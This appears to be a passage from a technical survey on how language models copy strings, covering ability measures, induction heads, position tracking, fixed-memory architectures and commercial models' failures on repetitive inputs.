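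They therefore add a condition. A model has an ability if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They count a model as "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They don't claim that the model has intentions or a will.

To make this precise for a language model, they propose testing whether the output changes when a relevant part of the input changes and stays the same when an irrelevant part changes. For copying, a researcher could change one letter of the source and, separately, replace "copy the letters" with "repeat the letters". The model that always writes 300 b's fails because its output doesn't change with the source.

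In a full evaluation, the researcher would run many test items under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that did not count as attempts under a criterion fixed in advance, and calculate how often the rest were correct. Suppose a model gives 30 correct copies, 10 wrong copies and 10 Python programs. If all the copies count as attempts and the programs do not, the model succeeds in 60% of its replies but 75% of its attempts. If most replies were programs, the few remaining attempts would be weak evidence of whether the model can copy.

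This account can explain some large effects of prompts. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples can lead a model to try the intended task, while step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. LLaMA2-7B did much better at naming data formats with twelve examples than with six, perhaps because the extra examples showed it what to do.

The account also affects how researchers should compare models. If a prompt suits one model better than another, using it for both compares their abilities unfairly. Harding and Sharadin would look for the best conditions for each model. Someone who has to use a model with a fixed prompt has a narrower question, and they would answer it by testing with that prompt.

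The main difficulty is telling a failed attempt to copy from output that was not an attempt. Suppose a model tries to copy 1,000 random letters and gets letter 412 wrong. When the researcher rewords the request, it gets letter 733 wrong instead. The output has changed although the source has not, so under a strict reading of the test the model did not try to copy the letters. Correct copies would stay the same when the request is reworded, because there is only one correct output. The test would therefore discard many failures and keep the successes, making the model look more reliable than it is.

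A looser test could check whether most of the output follows the source. If the researcher changes letter 100 from g to w, the output should have a w at or near the same place. But the researcher would have to decide how close a failed copy must be to count as an attempt, and the measured ability would depend on that choice. Harding and Sharadin say their test is only one option and that behaviour alone may not settle the matter. They suggest that researchers may need to look at the computation inside the model.

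Another problem arises if a model never tries. Developers might train a model so thoroughly against writing hate speech that no prompt could make it write any. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it has the ability. As a possible repair, Harding and Sharadin would require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would carry out the action.

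It is also hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because it might succeed with a prompt that nobody has tested.

### Expected accuracy and repeated attempts

Other measures count how often replies are correct, without asking whether the model tried. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define the expected accuracy of a model on an input x as

μ(x) = the probability that a randomly sampled reply to x is correct

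They found that a single reply can be a poor guide to this probability. Among questions that a model answered wrongly on one attempt, expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.

They mainly study capability calibration, which is how well a forecast of success, s, matches the model's expected accuracy, μ, on an input. They measure the error as (s − μ)², averaged over all inputs. Suppose a model copies a certain string correctly in 60% of attempts. A forecast of 0.6 has an error of 0. But if a researcher compares that forecast with a single reply, the squared error is 0.16 when the reply is correct and 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.24 that is due entirely to the randomness of the replies.

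The difference matters when predicting what happens over many attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues used the result of one reply from Qwen3-8B to predict whether the model would solve each problem at least once in a given number of attempts. The mean squared error rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64. They also trained a simple predictor on the model's internal activations to estimate expected accuracy, and its error fell from 0.047 to 0.013 over the same range.

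If the attempts on an input are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that copies a string correctly in 2% of attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of producing at least one correct copy in 100 independent attempts. Saying that this model can copy the string is misleading without adding that it fails 98 times out of 100. Someone also has to find the correct copy among the others. A program can do this by comparing each copy with the source, but a program that has the source could copy it without the model.

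*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) defines "accuracy" as the average success rate per attempt and "capability" as the average chance of at least one success in k attempts. One model can have higher accuracy than another but lower capability. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of copying any string correctly on each attempt, while model B always copies one string in ten correctly and always fails on the rest. B has higher accuracy (10% against 2%), but with 100 attempts per string, A has higher capability (87% against 10%).

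Kim and colleagues found a similar divergence in practice. They trained a small mathematics model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy on test problems rose from 63% to 75%, but its capability did not improve. Of the problems it had solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts before training, 83% rose to more than 128 successes. Of those it had solved only one to four times, 17% fell to zero.

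Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, even this model will succeed. If it had only 26 letters and an end marker to choose from, it would copy a given five-letter string and then stop about once in 387 million attempts. After 1.2 billion attempts, it would probably have done so at least once. Kim and colleagues deal with this by requiring a minimum success rate, typically between 0.1% and 1%. Their usual 256 attempts are too few to show that a model falls below that minimum, because even 256 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1.2%.

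At temperature 0, repeated requests should give the same reply, so the expected accuracy on each string is either 0 or 1, and more attempts do not help. An average accuracy of 60% then means that the model copies 60% of the strings and fails on the other 40%.

### The longest string a model can copy reliably

Accuracy at one length gives little idea of a model's limits. Researchers can instead make the task harder until success falls to a chosen rate. If each token independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the rate of exact copies falls to 95% at about 51 tokens and to 50% at about 693. Either length could be reported as the model's capacity, so researchers need to report the chosen success rate with it. They can use the same method for counting by increasing the number of items.

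The lengths used in a test limit how precisely it can locate the threshold. If a model passes at 400 letters and fails at 800, the threshold could be anywhere between them. Wen and colleagues group strings of different lengths together, for example from 1,024 to 2,046 tokens. With a token accuracy of 99.9%, a model would exactly copy 36% of the shortest strings in this group and 13% of the longest, but the group average would be 22%.

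Kutomanov applied the idea of capacity to the word-replacement task, treating the number of rules as the load. The study tested GPT-4o mini with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words, which produced 642,430 replacements to check. Kutomanov then used a statistical model to estimate how success depended on the number of rules, a rule's place in the list, the length of the text, the position in the answer and the share of words to replace.

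The published capacity is about 37–38 rules at the 95% level and 44–46 at the 50% level for short texts in which few words need replacing. When every word needs replacing, it falls to about 18–19 rules at the 95% level and 30 at the 50% level.

Kutomanov acknowledges that these figures are not the points at which individual replacements succeed 95% or 50% of the time. The calculation uses the logarithm of the odds of success, which starts at 18.8 under the lightest load and has to stay above about 5.0 for a 95% success rate. It adds the penalties for using every rule in the list until their total reaches the difference, but each replacement uses only one rule. With 37 rules, the fitted curves imply a loss of only about 2.8 for a replacement that uses the last rule, so its success rate would still be far above 95%.

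The lightest load is also idealised, since a short text can't contain 37 different words to replace and still need few replacements. The capacity is therefore more useful for comparing models tested in the same way than for predicting how many rules a user can safely put in a prompt.

For copying, a researcher can measure capacity more directly by testing exact match at several lengths. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of 100 strings of 200 letters. Of the 1,000 replies, 720 are correct copies, 180 are faulty copies and 100 are programs. The model copies 90 of the strings correctly at least once. In further tests, exact match falls to 95% at 60 letters and to 50% at 350.

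| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | How often is a single reply a perfect copy? | 72% |
| Success when the model tries | How often does it succeed if it attempts to copy? | 80% |
| Expected accuracy on one string | How likely is a correct copy of this particular string? | Varies by string |
| Success in 10 attempts | How often is at least one of 10 copies perfect? | 90% |
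| Capacity at 95% | How long can a string be if 95% of copies must be perfect? | 60 letters |
| Capacity at 50% | At what length does the model fail half the time? | 350 letters |

If a software agent has one attempt to write a 200-letter key into a file, its expected success rate is 72%. A prompt that stopped the model from writing programs might raise this to about 80%. For keys of up to 60 letters, the model would already meet a standard of 95% success.

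## How transformers copy

Two models can get the same score on a copy test but copy in different ways. Wen and colleagues distinguish two methods. In content matching, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and writes the token that followed. In position tracking, it keeps track of its place in the source string and writes the token there. Both work on most random strings, but content matching becomes unreliable when a string repeats itself.

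Training on ordinary text gives models plenty of practice at copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in a popular set of training documents appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

### Content matching, token by token

Suppose the source is "k q a f q m", with each letter as one token. The prompt consists of a start token, the six letters, an end-of-input token and a copy token, in that order.

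Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which carry out separate attention computations with their own queries, keys and values. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and stores the token it finds there:

| Token | k | q | a | f | q | m | end of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored previous token | start | k | q | a | f | q | m |

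In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token with these stored tokens. If the model has just written k, the head attends to the first q, because it is the only token that has k stored with it. The head then raises q's score, and the model writes q.

At the next step, this simple version fails. Both a and m have q stored with them, so the head divides its attention between the two and cannot tell which should come next. If the early layer stores the last two tokens instead of one, a is stored with "k q" and m with "f q". The model can then finish the copy:

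| Last two tokens written | What follows them in the source | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| k q | a | a |
| q a | f | f |
| a f | q | q |
| f q | m | m |
| q m | end of input | end marker |

The first two letters need a different method, because the model has not yet written two letters to match.

A single layer is not enough for this kind of copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that, before the first layer runs, the current token and the token that should come next share no information. If q follows k in the source, the q carries no sign of that k until the previous-token head adds one.

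In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) tested one-layer networks on a look-up task. The networks read pairs such as "A 6 I 9 C 7" and had to return the values for several keys. A one-layer transformer got 2% right. With a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with nearby ones, it got 99%. The convolution probably serves the same function as the previous-token head.

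### Position tracking on the same string

Position tracking works the same way whichever letters are in the string. In a design by Guo and colleagues, the first layer records each token's distance from the last boundary token. This is the start token for the source and the copy token for the copy. The six source letters are therefore at distances 1 to 6, and the end-of-input token is at distance 7.

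After the model has written "k q", the current token is at distance 2 from the copy token. The second layer adds one and fetches the source token at distance 3, which is "a". The two q's are at distances 2 and 5, so the second layer can distinguish them. After the sixth letter, the second layer fetches the end-of-input token and the model stops. The same steps would copy six identical letters.

This is harder for a transformer than it sounds, because it has to adjust how far back it attends to the length of the source. Encodings such as RoPE make it easy to attend a fixed number of tokens back. In this prompt, the next letter to copy is always seven tokens back, but if the source had ten letters, it would be eleven.

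Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer can copy every binary string of up to five tokens if its positional encoding depends only on the distance between tokens. They also proved that two layers with RoPE are enough to copy strings up to a length that grows with the size of the network's parameters.

Guo and colleagues record distance by rotating the values, so that the vector a head returns encodes how far away the boundary token is. They do this because RoPE's rotations change only the attention weights, and changing the weights makes no difference when all the values being averaged are identical.

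Each head uses a different period and records the remainder after dividing the distance by it. With periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, a distance of 17 gives the remainders 2, 3, 6 and 4. No other distance below 5,005, the product of the periods, gives the same four remainders.

They trained three such two-layer networks on strings of up to 2,000 letters, and all three copied perfectly at every length tested in that range. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, average accuracy was 98.0% on random strings and 99.8% on strings of identical letters. Accuracy on random strings collapsed just beyond 5,005 letters, where the remainders start to repeat. Content matching would not predict a collapse at that length, so the collapse is good evidence that the networks tracked position.

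### What ordinary transformers learn

Standard transformers seem to combine the two methods. Wen and colleagues trained a small two-layer RoPE model on binary strings of up to 100 tokens and examined its attention on a string it failed to copy. In the first layer, some attention went to the boundary tokens, which a model could use to track position, and some went to tokens a fixed distance back, as in content matching. In the second layer, the head attended to the correct source token but also to nearby wrong tokens at regular intervals.

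Attention patterns alone cannot prove which method a model used to produce its answer. The training data also affected how well models copied. Models trained on binary strings with equally likely symbols copied such strings perfectly, but did poorly when one symbol was more common and the strings contained more repetition. Training on the uneven strings largely removed this weakness for lengths seen in training, but the models still failed on longer strings.

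Large models can match content more loosely than by finding an identical run of tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, often saw heads that matched several earlier tokens only approximately. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examines 16 heads that retrieve what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A rule that chose the occurrence preceded by the longest run of matching tokens agreed with the heads only about half the time. The heads therefore use more than exact matches, though they may use those too.

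### Two scores for attention heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must raise the score of the token it attends to. They measure these two properties separately.

The prefix-matching score is measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times after a start token. It is a head's average attention weight from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. The score depends only on where the head attends.

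The copying score is calculated on 25 random tokens, which are not repeated. An attention head's output directly changes the scores of candidate tokens, and the calculation keeps only the increases above the average. The copying score is the share of these increases that goes to the token the head is attending to, rescaled so that 1 means the head raises only that token and −1 means it raises only others.

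A head needs both properties to be useful for content matching. A head that promotes whatever it attends to will promote the wrong token if it attends to the wrong place. Finding the match does not directly help to copy the token if the head passes on some other information.

Neither score measures the model's output. Other components can outweigh an induction head, because the output combines the effects of all the heads and the other parts of the network. The copying score also omits any effect the head has through later layers. Because both tests use short random sequences, a head with a high score may still fail to find the right place in a string of 2,000 tokens.

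Godey and Artzi show how far induction-head scores can diverge from copying performance. They gave language models an extra output component that compares the current state with every earlier position and can directly raise the probability of the token found there. They presented a random sequence twice and measured how well each model predicted the second copy. They counted an attention head as an induction head if its average weight on the correct earlier token was above 0.3.

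On sequences of 128 tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the extra component had 4 induction heads, while standard models had 13 to 15. Yet the models with fewer heads copied better. Their extra component did part of the copying, and the head count did not include it.

At 2,048 tokens, a standard model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 on the repeated half. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so lower is better. Although the model had induction heads, its predictions at this length were worse than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have produced a loss of 10.8.

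The output layer can be an obstacle too. Godey and Artzi trained 135-million-parameter models on sequences that repeated a single symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 tokens, the standard model reached only 34% accuracy, while a model with an extra component solved the task. They argue that a standard output layer loses most of the training signal it should pass back to the rest of the network.

### Removing induction heads

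A more direct way to test whether a model relies on an attention head is to disable it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) does this with Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. The paper ranks the heads by prefix-matching score, using 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of Llama's heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

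They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with their average outputs on ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In one task, the models had to label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. Each prompt included ten labelled examples, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

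| Heads disabled | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% by prefix matching | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% by prefix matching | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Disabling about ten heads in Llama removed most of its advantage over guessing, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced that advantage by 5.4 percentage points. The effect on InternLM2 was smaller but still much larger than in the control.

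Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked their attention to labels, line breaks and colons that had followed similar tokens. With the top 1% of heads blocked this way, Llama scored 65.3% and InternLM2 scored 72.1%. Most of the damage therefore came from losing this attention pattern rather than whatever else the heads did.

This is strong evidence that the models used these heads to label patterns, but only indirect evidence about copying. The correct answer was a single label, so the models never had to reproduce a string. The heads were also chosen by prefix matching alone, without checking their copying scores. A more direct test of copying would disable the same heads and measure exact match on random strings of several lengths.

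### How repetition limits content matching

Jelassi and colleagues studied how well transformers can, in principle, copy by content matching. For any n, they prove that a two-layer transformer exists whose copying error is lower than the probability that the source contains the same n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) twice. This holds for any distribution of strings whose length L is between 2n and Dⁿ, where D is the number of letters in the alphabet.

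The first layer collects the last n tokens at each position. Some of its heads average the vectors of only the most recent tokens. For example, subtracting twice the average of the last two vectors from three times the average of the last three leaves the third-to-last vector. Repeating this with different window sizes recovers each of the n tokens.

The second layer compares the n tokens just written with the n tokens stored at each position in the source. If every n-gram is unique, only the correct position matches on all n. The network multiplies the comparison scores by a large number, so the softmax gives almost all the weight to that position. For the first n letters, there is no full n-gram to match, so the network tracks position instead, pairing positions in the source and the copy by their distance from the start and copy tokens, respectively.

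For strings of independent, equally likely letters, a simple argument limits the probability of a repeated n-gram. Any two starting places have the same n letters after them with probability 1/Dⁿ. There are fewer than L² pairs of starting places, so the probability that at least one pair matches is below

L² / Dⁿ

With 300 letters, an alphabet of 26 and n = 5, this is 90,000 / 11,881,376, or about 0.8%. The true probability is about half that, because the number of pairs is closer to L²/2.

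| Length | Alphabet | n | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26 letters | 5 | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 26 letters | 5 | 76% |
| 3,000 | 26 letters | 7 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 2 letters | 5 | None; a repeat is certain |
| 300 | 2 letters | 24 | 0.5% |

A string ten times as long needs only slightly longer n-grams, so the network can stay small. But with a two-letter alphabet, the network has to match 24 letters at a time to get the bound below 1% for a 300-letter string.

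The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It also does not cover whether the model stops after the last letter. Guo and colleagues proved that this omission is a serious limitation for networks like this one, which have short or unlimited attention windows and no other positional information.

Their proof relies on rounding. A computer adds up attention contributions with limited precision, and after enough identical contributions, one more no longer changes the rounded sum. The model therefore makes the same prediction before and after the last letter of a long run of identical letters, so if it correctly writes the last letter, it writes another instead of stopping. Making the network wider does not help. The proof applies when the precision is low enough relative to the string's length, and does not cover RoPE.

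### Testing for content matching

Jelassi and colleagues tested how trained transformers copy by drawing random strings and overwriting one n-gram in each with a copy of another from the same string, so that the same n-gram appeared twice, usually followed by different letters. Only duplicates of five or more letters made copying noticeably less accurate. The transformer's accuracy on ordinary random strings also closely matched that of a perfect 5-gram copier. These results suggest that the transformer had learned something like 5-gram matching.

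They also trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens until the models copied them perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000 tokens. Transformers with RoPE did worse on long strings than transformers with no positional encoding or with ALiBi, which lowers attention to distant tokens. Hard-ALiBi, which uses the same short and unlimited attention windows as the theorem, did best and copied almost perfectly up to 1,000 tokens.

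### Models with a fixed amount of memory

A transformer keeps keys and values for every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the input. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM and newer state space models such as Mamba compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. They need less memory for long texts, but the size of the state limits what they can copy.

After such a model has read the source, everything it will write depends on its state. If two different sources lead to the same state, the model writes the same output for both, so at least one copy is wrong. The number of strings it can copy correctly therefore cannot exceed its number of possible states. For a model with |S| states and uniformly random strings, Jelassi and colleagues prove that

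error ≥ 1 − |S| / Dᴸ

A random letter from an alphabet of 26 contains log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information, so a string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits. A model with 1,400 bits of state could copy at most about one in 1,100 such strings, however many parameters it had.

Real models often have far more state than this. Jelassi and colleagues note that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same calculation, it could hold about 6,800 random letters. The theorem therefore can't explain why a model with a state of that size fails on a few hundred letters. The model may not have learned how to store and retrieve them.

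Jelassi and colleagues compared transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters each, and an LSTM with about 40 million. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers, and the LSTM did not learn the task. For strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed only about 10 times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM needed about 100 times as many.

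Mamba and the LSTM also learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly when trained on those lengths. But their accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined more slowly.

In another experiment, models had to find an n-gram in a string and write the tokens that followed it. When the n-gram was given after the string, the model had to store the whole string, and Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the n-gram was given first, the model could ignore everything in the string except the n-gram and the tokens that followed it. Mamba then succeeded at every length tested and did better than some of the transformers.

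### Pythia and Mamba

Jelassi and colleagues also compared two families of existing language models, Pythia transformers and Mamba models, at similar sizes. Both families were trained on the same text and used the same tokenizer. The Mamba models were usually slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

Each copy prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to write the rest of the third copy. The smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did much better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. Shuffling the words made the passages harder to compress and reduced Mamba's performance more than Pythia's. At 300 tokens, even the largest Mamba copied none of the shuffled passages correctly. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters copied strings of random letters almost perfectly.

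In the phone-book test, the prompt listed random names and numbers, gave two worked examples and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia again beat the largest Mamba. On questions about a short paragraph, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and Mamba models did about equally well, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

### Newer fixed-memory and hybrid models

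These comparisons date from 2024, and later work has changed how to interpret them. Okpekpe and Orvieto repeated the copy experiment with Mamba models of different shapes:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

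Jelassi and colleagues had used a Mamba with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the shape that scored 16% here. A wider, shallower Mamba with the same number of parameters copied perfectly. The learning rate, which controls how much training changes the parameters at each step, also mattered. Mamba worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, while the transformer worked across a wide range. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from the model's shape and training settings. The theorem still holds, since a wider Mamba has a larger state.

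Memory size does not explain every failure either. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) reports that Mamba can fail to retrieve information even when the question comes first and the state is large enough. This limits the earlier finding that putting the n-gram first solved Mamba's problem.

Newer fixed-memory models still have trouble with retrieval. Gated DeltaNet can store only a limited number of pairs in its state, and *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) found that the model's accuracy fell beyond that number. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports good results on some retrieval tasks, but a comparable transformer was substantially better overall. The paper predicts that developers will mainly use fixed-memory layers alongside attention in hybrid models.

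Several existing models are hybrids that combine attention with a fixed-size recurrent state. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested what each part does by letting a model read a text, then keeping either the keys and values from attention or the fixed-size state, and resetting the other. The model could not use the fixed-size state to look up particular items.

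*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for Zamba2-7B, another hybrid. Disabling nine attention heads cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%, from 64.3% to 34.9%. Its scores on tasks that mainly test knowledge stayed at about 70%, so the heads seem to matter for using information in the prompt rather than for recalling facts.

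A model may be able to retrieve distant text without full attention in its main layers. Godey and Artzi tested models whose attention layers covered only the last 256 tokens. They hid a seven-digit number in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and asked for it. The standard version found the number 14.3% of the time, while a version with an added copying component found it 99.4% of the time. The component keeps a key for every earlier token, so its memory use still grows with the length of the text.

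Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. So its huge overrun when asked for 300 b's may have come from either type of layer or from how the two work together.

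## Copying strings that contain repetition

A model that copies by content matching can continue from the wrong place when the same run of tokens occurs more than once. Repetitive strings should therefore be harder to copy than random ones, and two studies from 2026 found this in several leading commercial models. Wen and colleagues (July) used binary strings and lists of numbers, and Guo and colleagues (October) used strings of letters. Both teams also trained small models to look for the cause, and they proposed different remedies.

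### Random letters, blocks and identical letters

Guo and colleagues used source strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters. At each length, they tested 50 strings of each of three types:

- random strings, with every letter drawn independently
- block strings, made of runs of a single letter that average 101 letters
- identical strings, with the same letter throughout

Most short block strings are also identical strings, since about 75% of those with 30 letters consist of a single block. A 3,000-letter block string contains about 30 blocks. There are only 26 possible identical strings at each length, one for each letter, so a set of 50 must contain duplicates.

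The study tested Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the last two with two reasoning settings each. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on long repetitive ones. Both studies report the commercial models' accuracy in graphs rather than tables, so the general pattern is clearer than the exact percentages.

Qwen3.5's failures on 300-letter sources included writing 79,984 characters when asked for 300 b's, stopping too early when copying 300 i's, and, in a third case, returning nothing.

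The long reply probably ended only because the software cut it off at the output limit of 20,000 tokens. If Qwen3.5 wrote four b's per token, as OpenAI's tokenizer would, 79,984 letters would take 19,996 tokens.

### Binary strings and sensor readings

Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June 2026. They set Gemini to low reasoning and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen.

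The study uses three kinds of binary string. Both symbols are equally likely in uniform strings, while one is usually more common in imbalanced strings. The commercial models received imbalanced strings in which each token was an "a" with 95% probability and a "b" otherwise. About 77% of all five-token stretches in such a string are "a a a a a", so matching the last five tokens rarely identifies a single position in the string.

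Recursive strings start with one token. In each round, the program writes the current string twice with a random token in between:

| Round | Token inserted | String |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |

The final string contains "0 1 0 1 0 1 0" twice. Another 0 follows the first occurrence, and the string ends after the second. After 11 rounds, the string has 4,095 tokens and contains the same 2,047-token sequence twice, with one token in between. Even by matching the previous 2,000 tokens, a model could not determine whether to write the middle token or stop.

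The commercial models copied imbalanced and recursive strings of 128 to about 4,000 tokens, in five groups by length, with 50 strings of each kind per group. The study used uniform strings only for small models, so the evidence that commercial models copy random text well comes from Guo and colleagues.

In the Python list task, a program simulated nine kinds of signal, including a pendulum, a triangle wave and a train of pulses. For each list, it calculated one cycle of 2 to 10 readings, rounded them to two decimal places and repeated the cycle until it had 200, 300, 400 or 500 values. A list of 500 values therefore contains at least 50 cycles. The task had 50 lists at each length.

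All five models became less accurate as the inputs grew longer, and accuracy often fell well below 50%. Wen and colleagues also trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 200,000 examples of copying imbalanced strings, with source strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The trained model still failed on many of the test strings.

### Varying repetition at a fixed length

A longer string gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even without repetition. To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, Wen and colleagues ran another test in which every string had 1,000 tokens. They drew a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 tokens, each "a" or "b", and repeated it to fill the string. They then switched each token to the other symbol with a probability p between 2% and 30%.

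A block of m tokens survives unchanged with probability

(1 − p)ᵐ

About 92% of four-token blocks survive if p is 2%, and about 32% if p is 25%. The study left out combinations with a survival rate below 30%, which leaves 16 combinations, or 800 strings for each model.

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks remained, regardless of block length. Since the string length and alphabet stayed the same, this is the best evidence in either study that repetition itself makes copying harder for commercial models.

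Exact match does not distinguish between two errors the models could have made. A model could lose its place among similar blocks and write one too many or too few, or it could continue the pattern where the source breaks it. The second error may be easy to make at p = 2%, where only about 20 of the 1,000 tokens break the pattern. Aligning the output with the source would separate the two, because the first error adds or omits tokens, while the second gets the switched tokens wrong.

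### Why stopping is the hard part

If the source is 300 b's, with one token per letter, the correct output at each of the first 300 steps is b, and copying a letter from anywhere in the source gives a b. Losing its place therefore doesn't cause the model to make an error until the end, when it has to distinguish having written 300 letters from having written 299.

A model can't use the letters alone to determine when to stop copying a repetitive string, because the last ten tokens are the same after 200 letters as after 300. In a random string, the last few letters usually occur only once in the source and are followed by the end-of-input token, so matching them to the source is enough to stop correctly.

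Block strings pose the same problem at every change of letter. If the source has 90 b's followed by 120 k's, the model has to switch after exactly 90 letters and stop after another 120.

A transformer gets some information about length without counting. For example, if an attention head gives equal weight to every token so far, the weight on the start token shrinks as the sequence grows. When the model copies a 300-letter string, there are 602 tokens after 299 copied letters, including the start, end-of-input and copy tokens, and 603 after 300. The weight on the start token falls from 1/602 to 1/603, a change of less than 0.2%. The network would have to continue at the first value and stop at the second, and the change is even smaller for longer strings.

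### How rounding can hide the length of a run

Rounding can make such small changes disappear. The bf16 format, which is common in machine learning, keeps eight significant binary digits. A program that starts at zero and keeps adding 1 in this format never gets past 256, because 257 rounds back to 256.

This effect is behind the proof by Guo and colleagues that some transformers cannot copy long identical strings. Step by step, it works as follows:

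1. A head adds up the contributions of earlier tokens from left to right, rounding after each addition. With p-bit numbers, repeatedly adding the same amount stops changing the sum after at most 2ᵖ additions.
2. All letters in an identical run enter the first layer as the same vector. Late in the run, a head adds up the text before the run, a long stretch of identical contributions, and a few nearby letters at fixed distances. A longer run only lengthens the middle stretch, whose sum has already stopped changing. From some point on, the first layer therefore gives the same output for every letter.
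3. The second layer now receives identical vectors, so the same argument applies to it, starting a little later in the run. It then applies to each further layer in turn.
4. After the last layer, the scores for the next token no longer depend on how long the run is.

The run length at which this is certain to have happened is

κ = (n₁ + 2ᵖ) + (n₂ + 2ᵖ) + … + (n_D + 2ᵖ)

where D is the number of layers and nᵢ is the distance beyond which the positional encoding in layer i stops changing. If the source has more than κ letters, the scores are the same just before the last letter as just after it. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token then either makes a mistake before the end of the copy or keeps writing the letter until its context window is full.

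A two-layer model with 8-bit numbers and no positional encoding has κ = 2 × 256 = 512, so it fails on every string of 513 or more identical letters. For six layers and 16-bit numbers, κ is 393,216, far more than the length of any string in these experiments. The sum may get stuck much sooner, as it does at 256 in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the proof does not guarantee this. Many programs add in 32-bit numbers, where a sum of ones gets stuck only at about 16.8 million. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other ways of adding up the contributions.

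The proof covers transformers with no positional encoding and those with Hard-ALiBi, if its attention windows are short enough. It also covers ALiBi if the software computes the distance penalty by repeated addition, because the penalty itself then stops growing. It does not cover ALiBi if the software multiplies the distance by a fixed slope. It also does not cover sinusoidal encodings, which add a pattern of waves to the token vectors, or RoPE.

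In practice, these other encodings failed too. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. The training strings were 80% block strings, 10% random and 10% identical. The table shows the share of strings of about 1,990 letters on which every prediction, including the end marker, was correct, averaged over three training runs. The last row shows the results for their own two-layer design.

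| Positional encoding | Type covered by the proof | Random | Blocks | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Hard-ALiBi | Yes | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| ALiBi, by multiplication | No | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Sinusoidal | No | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
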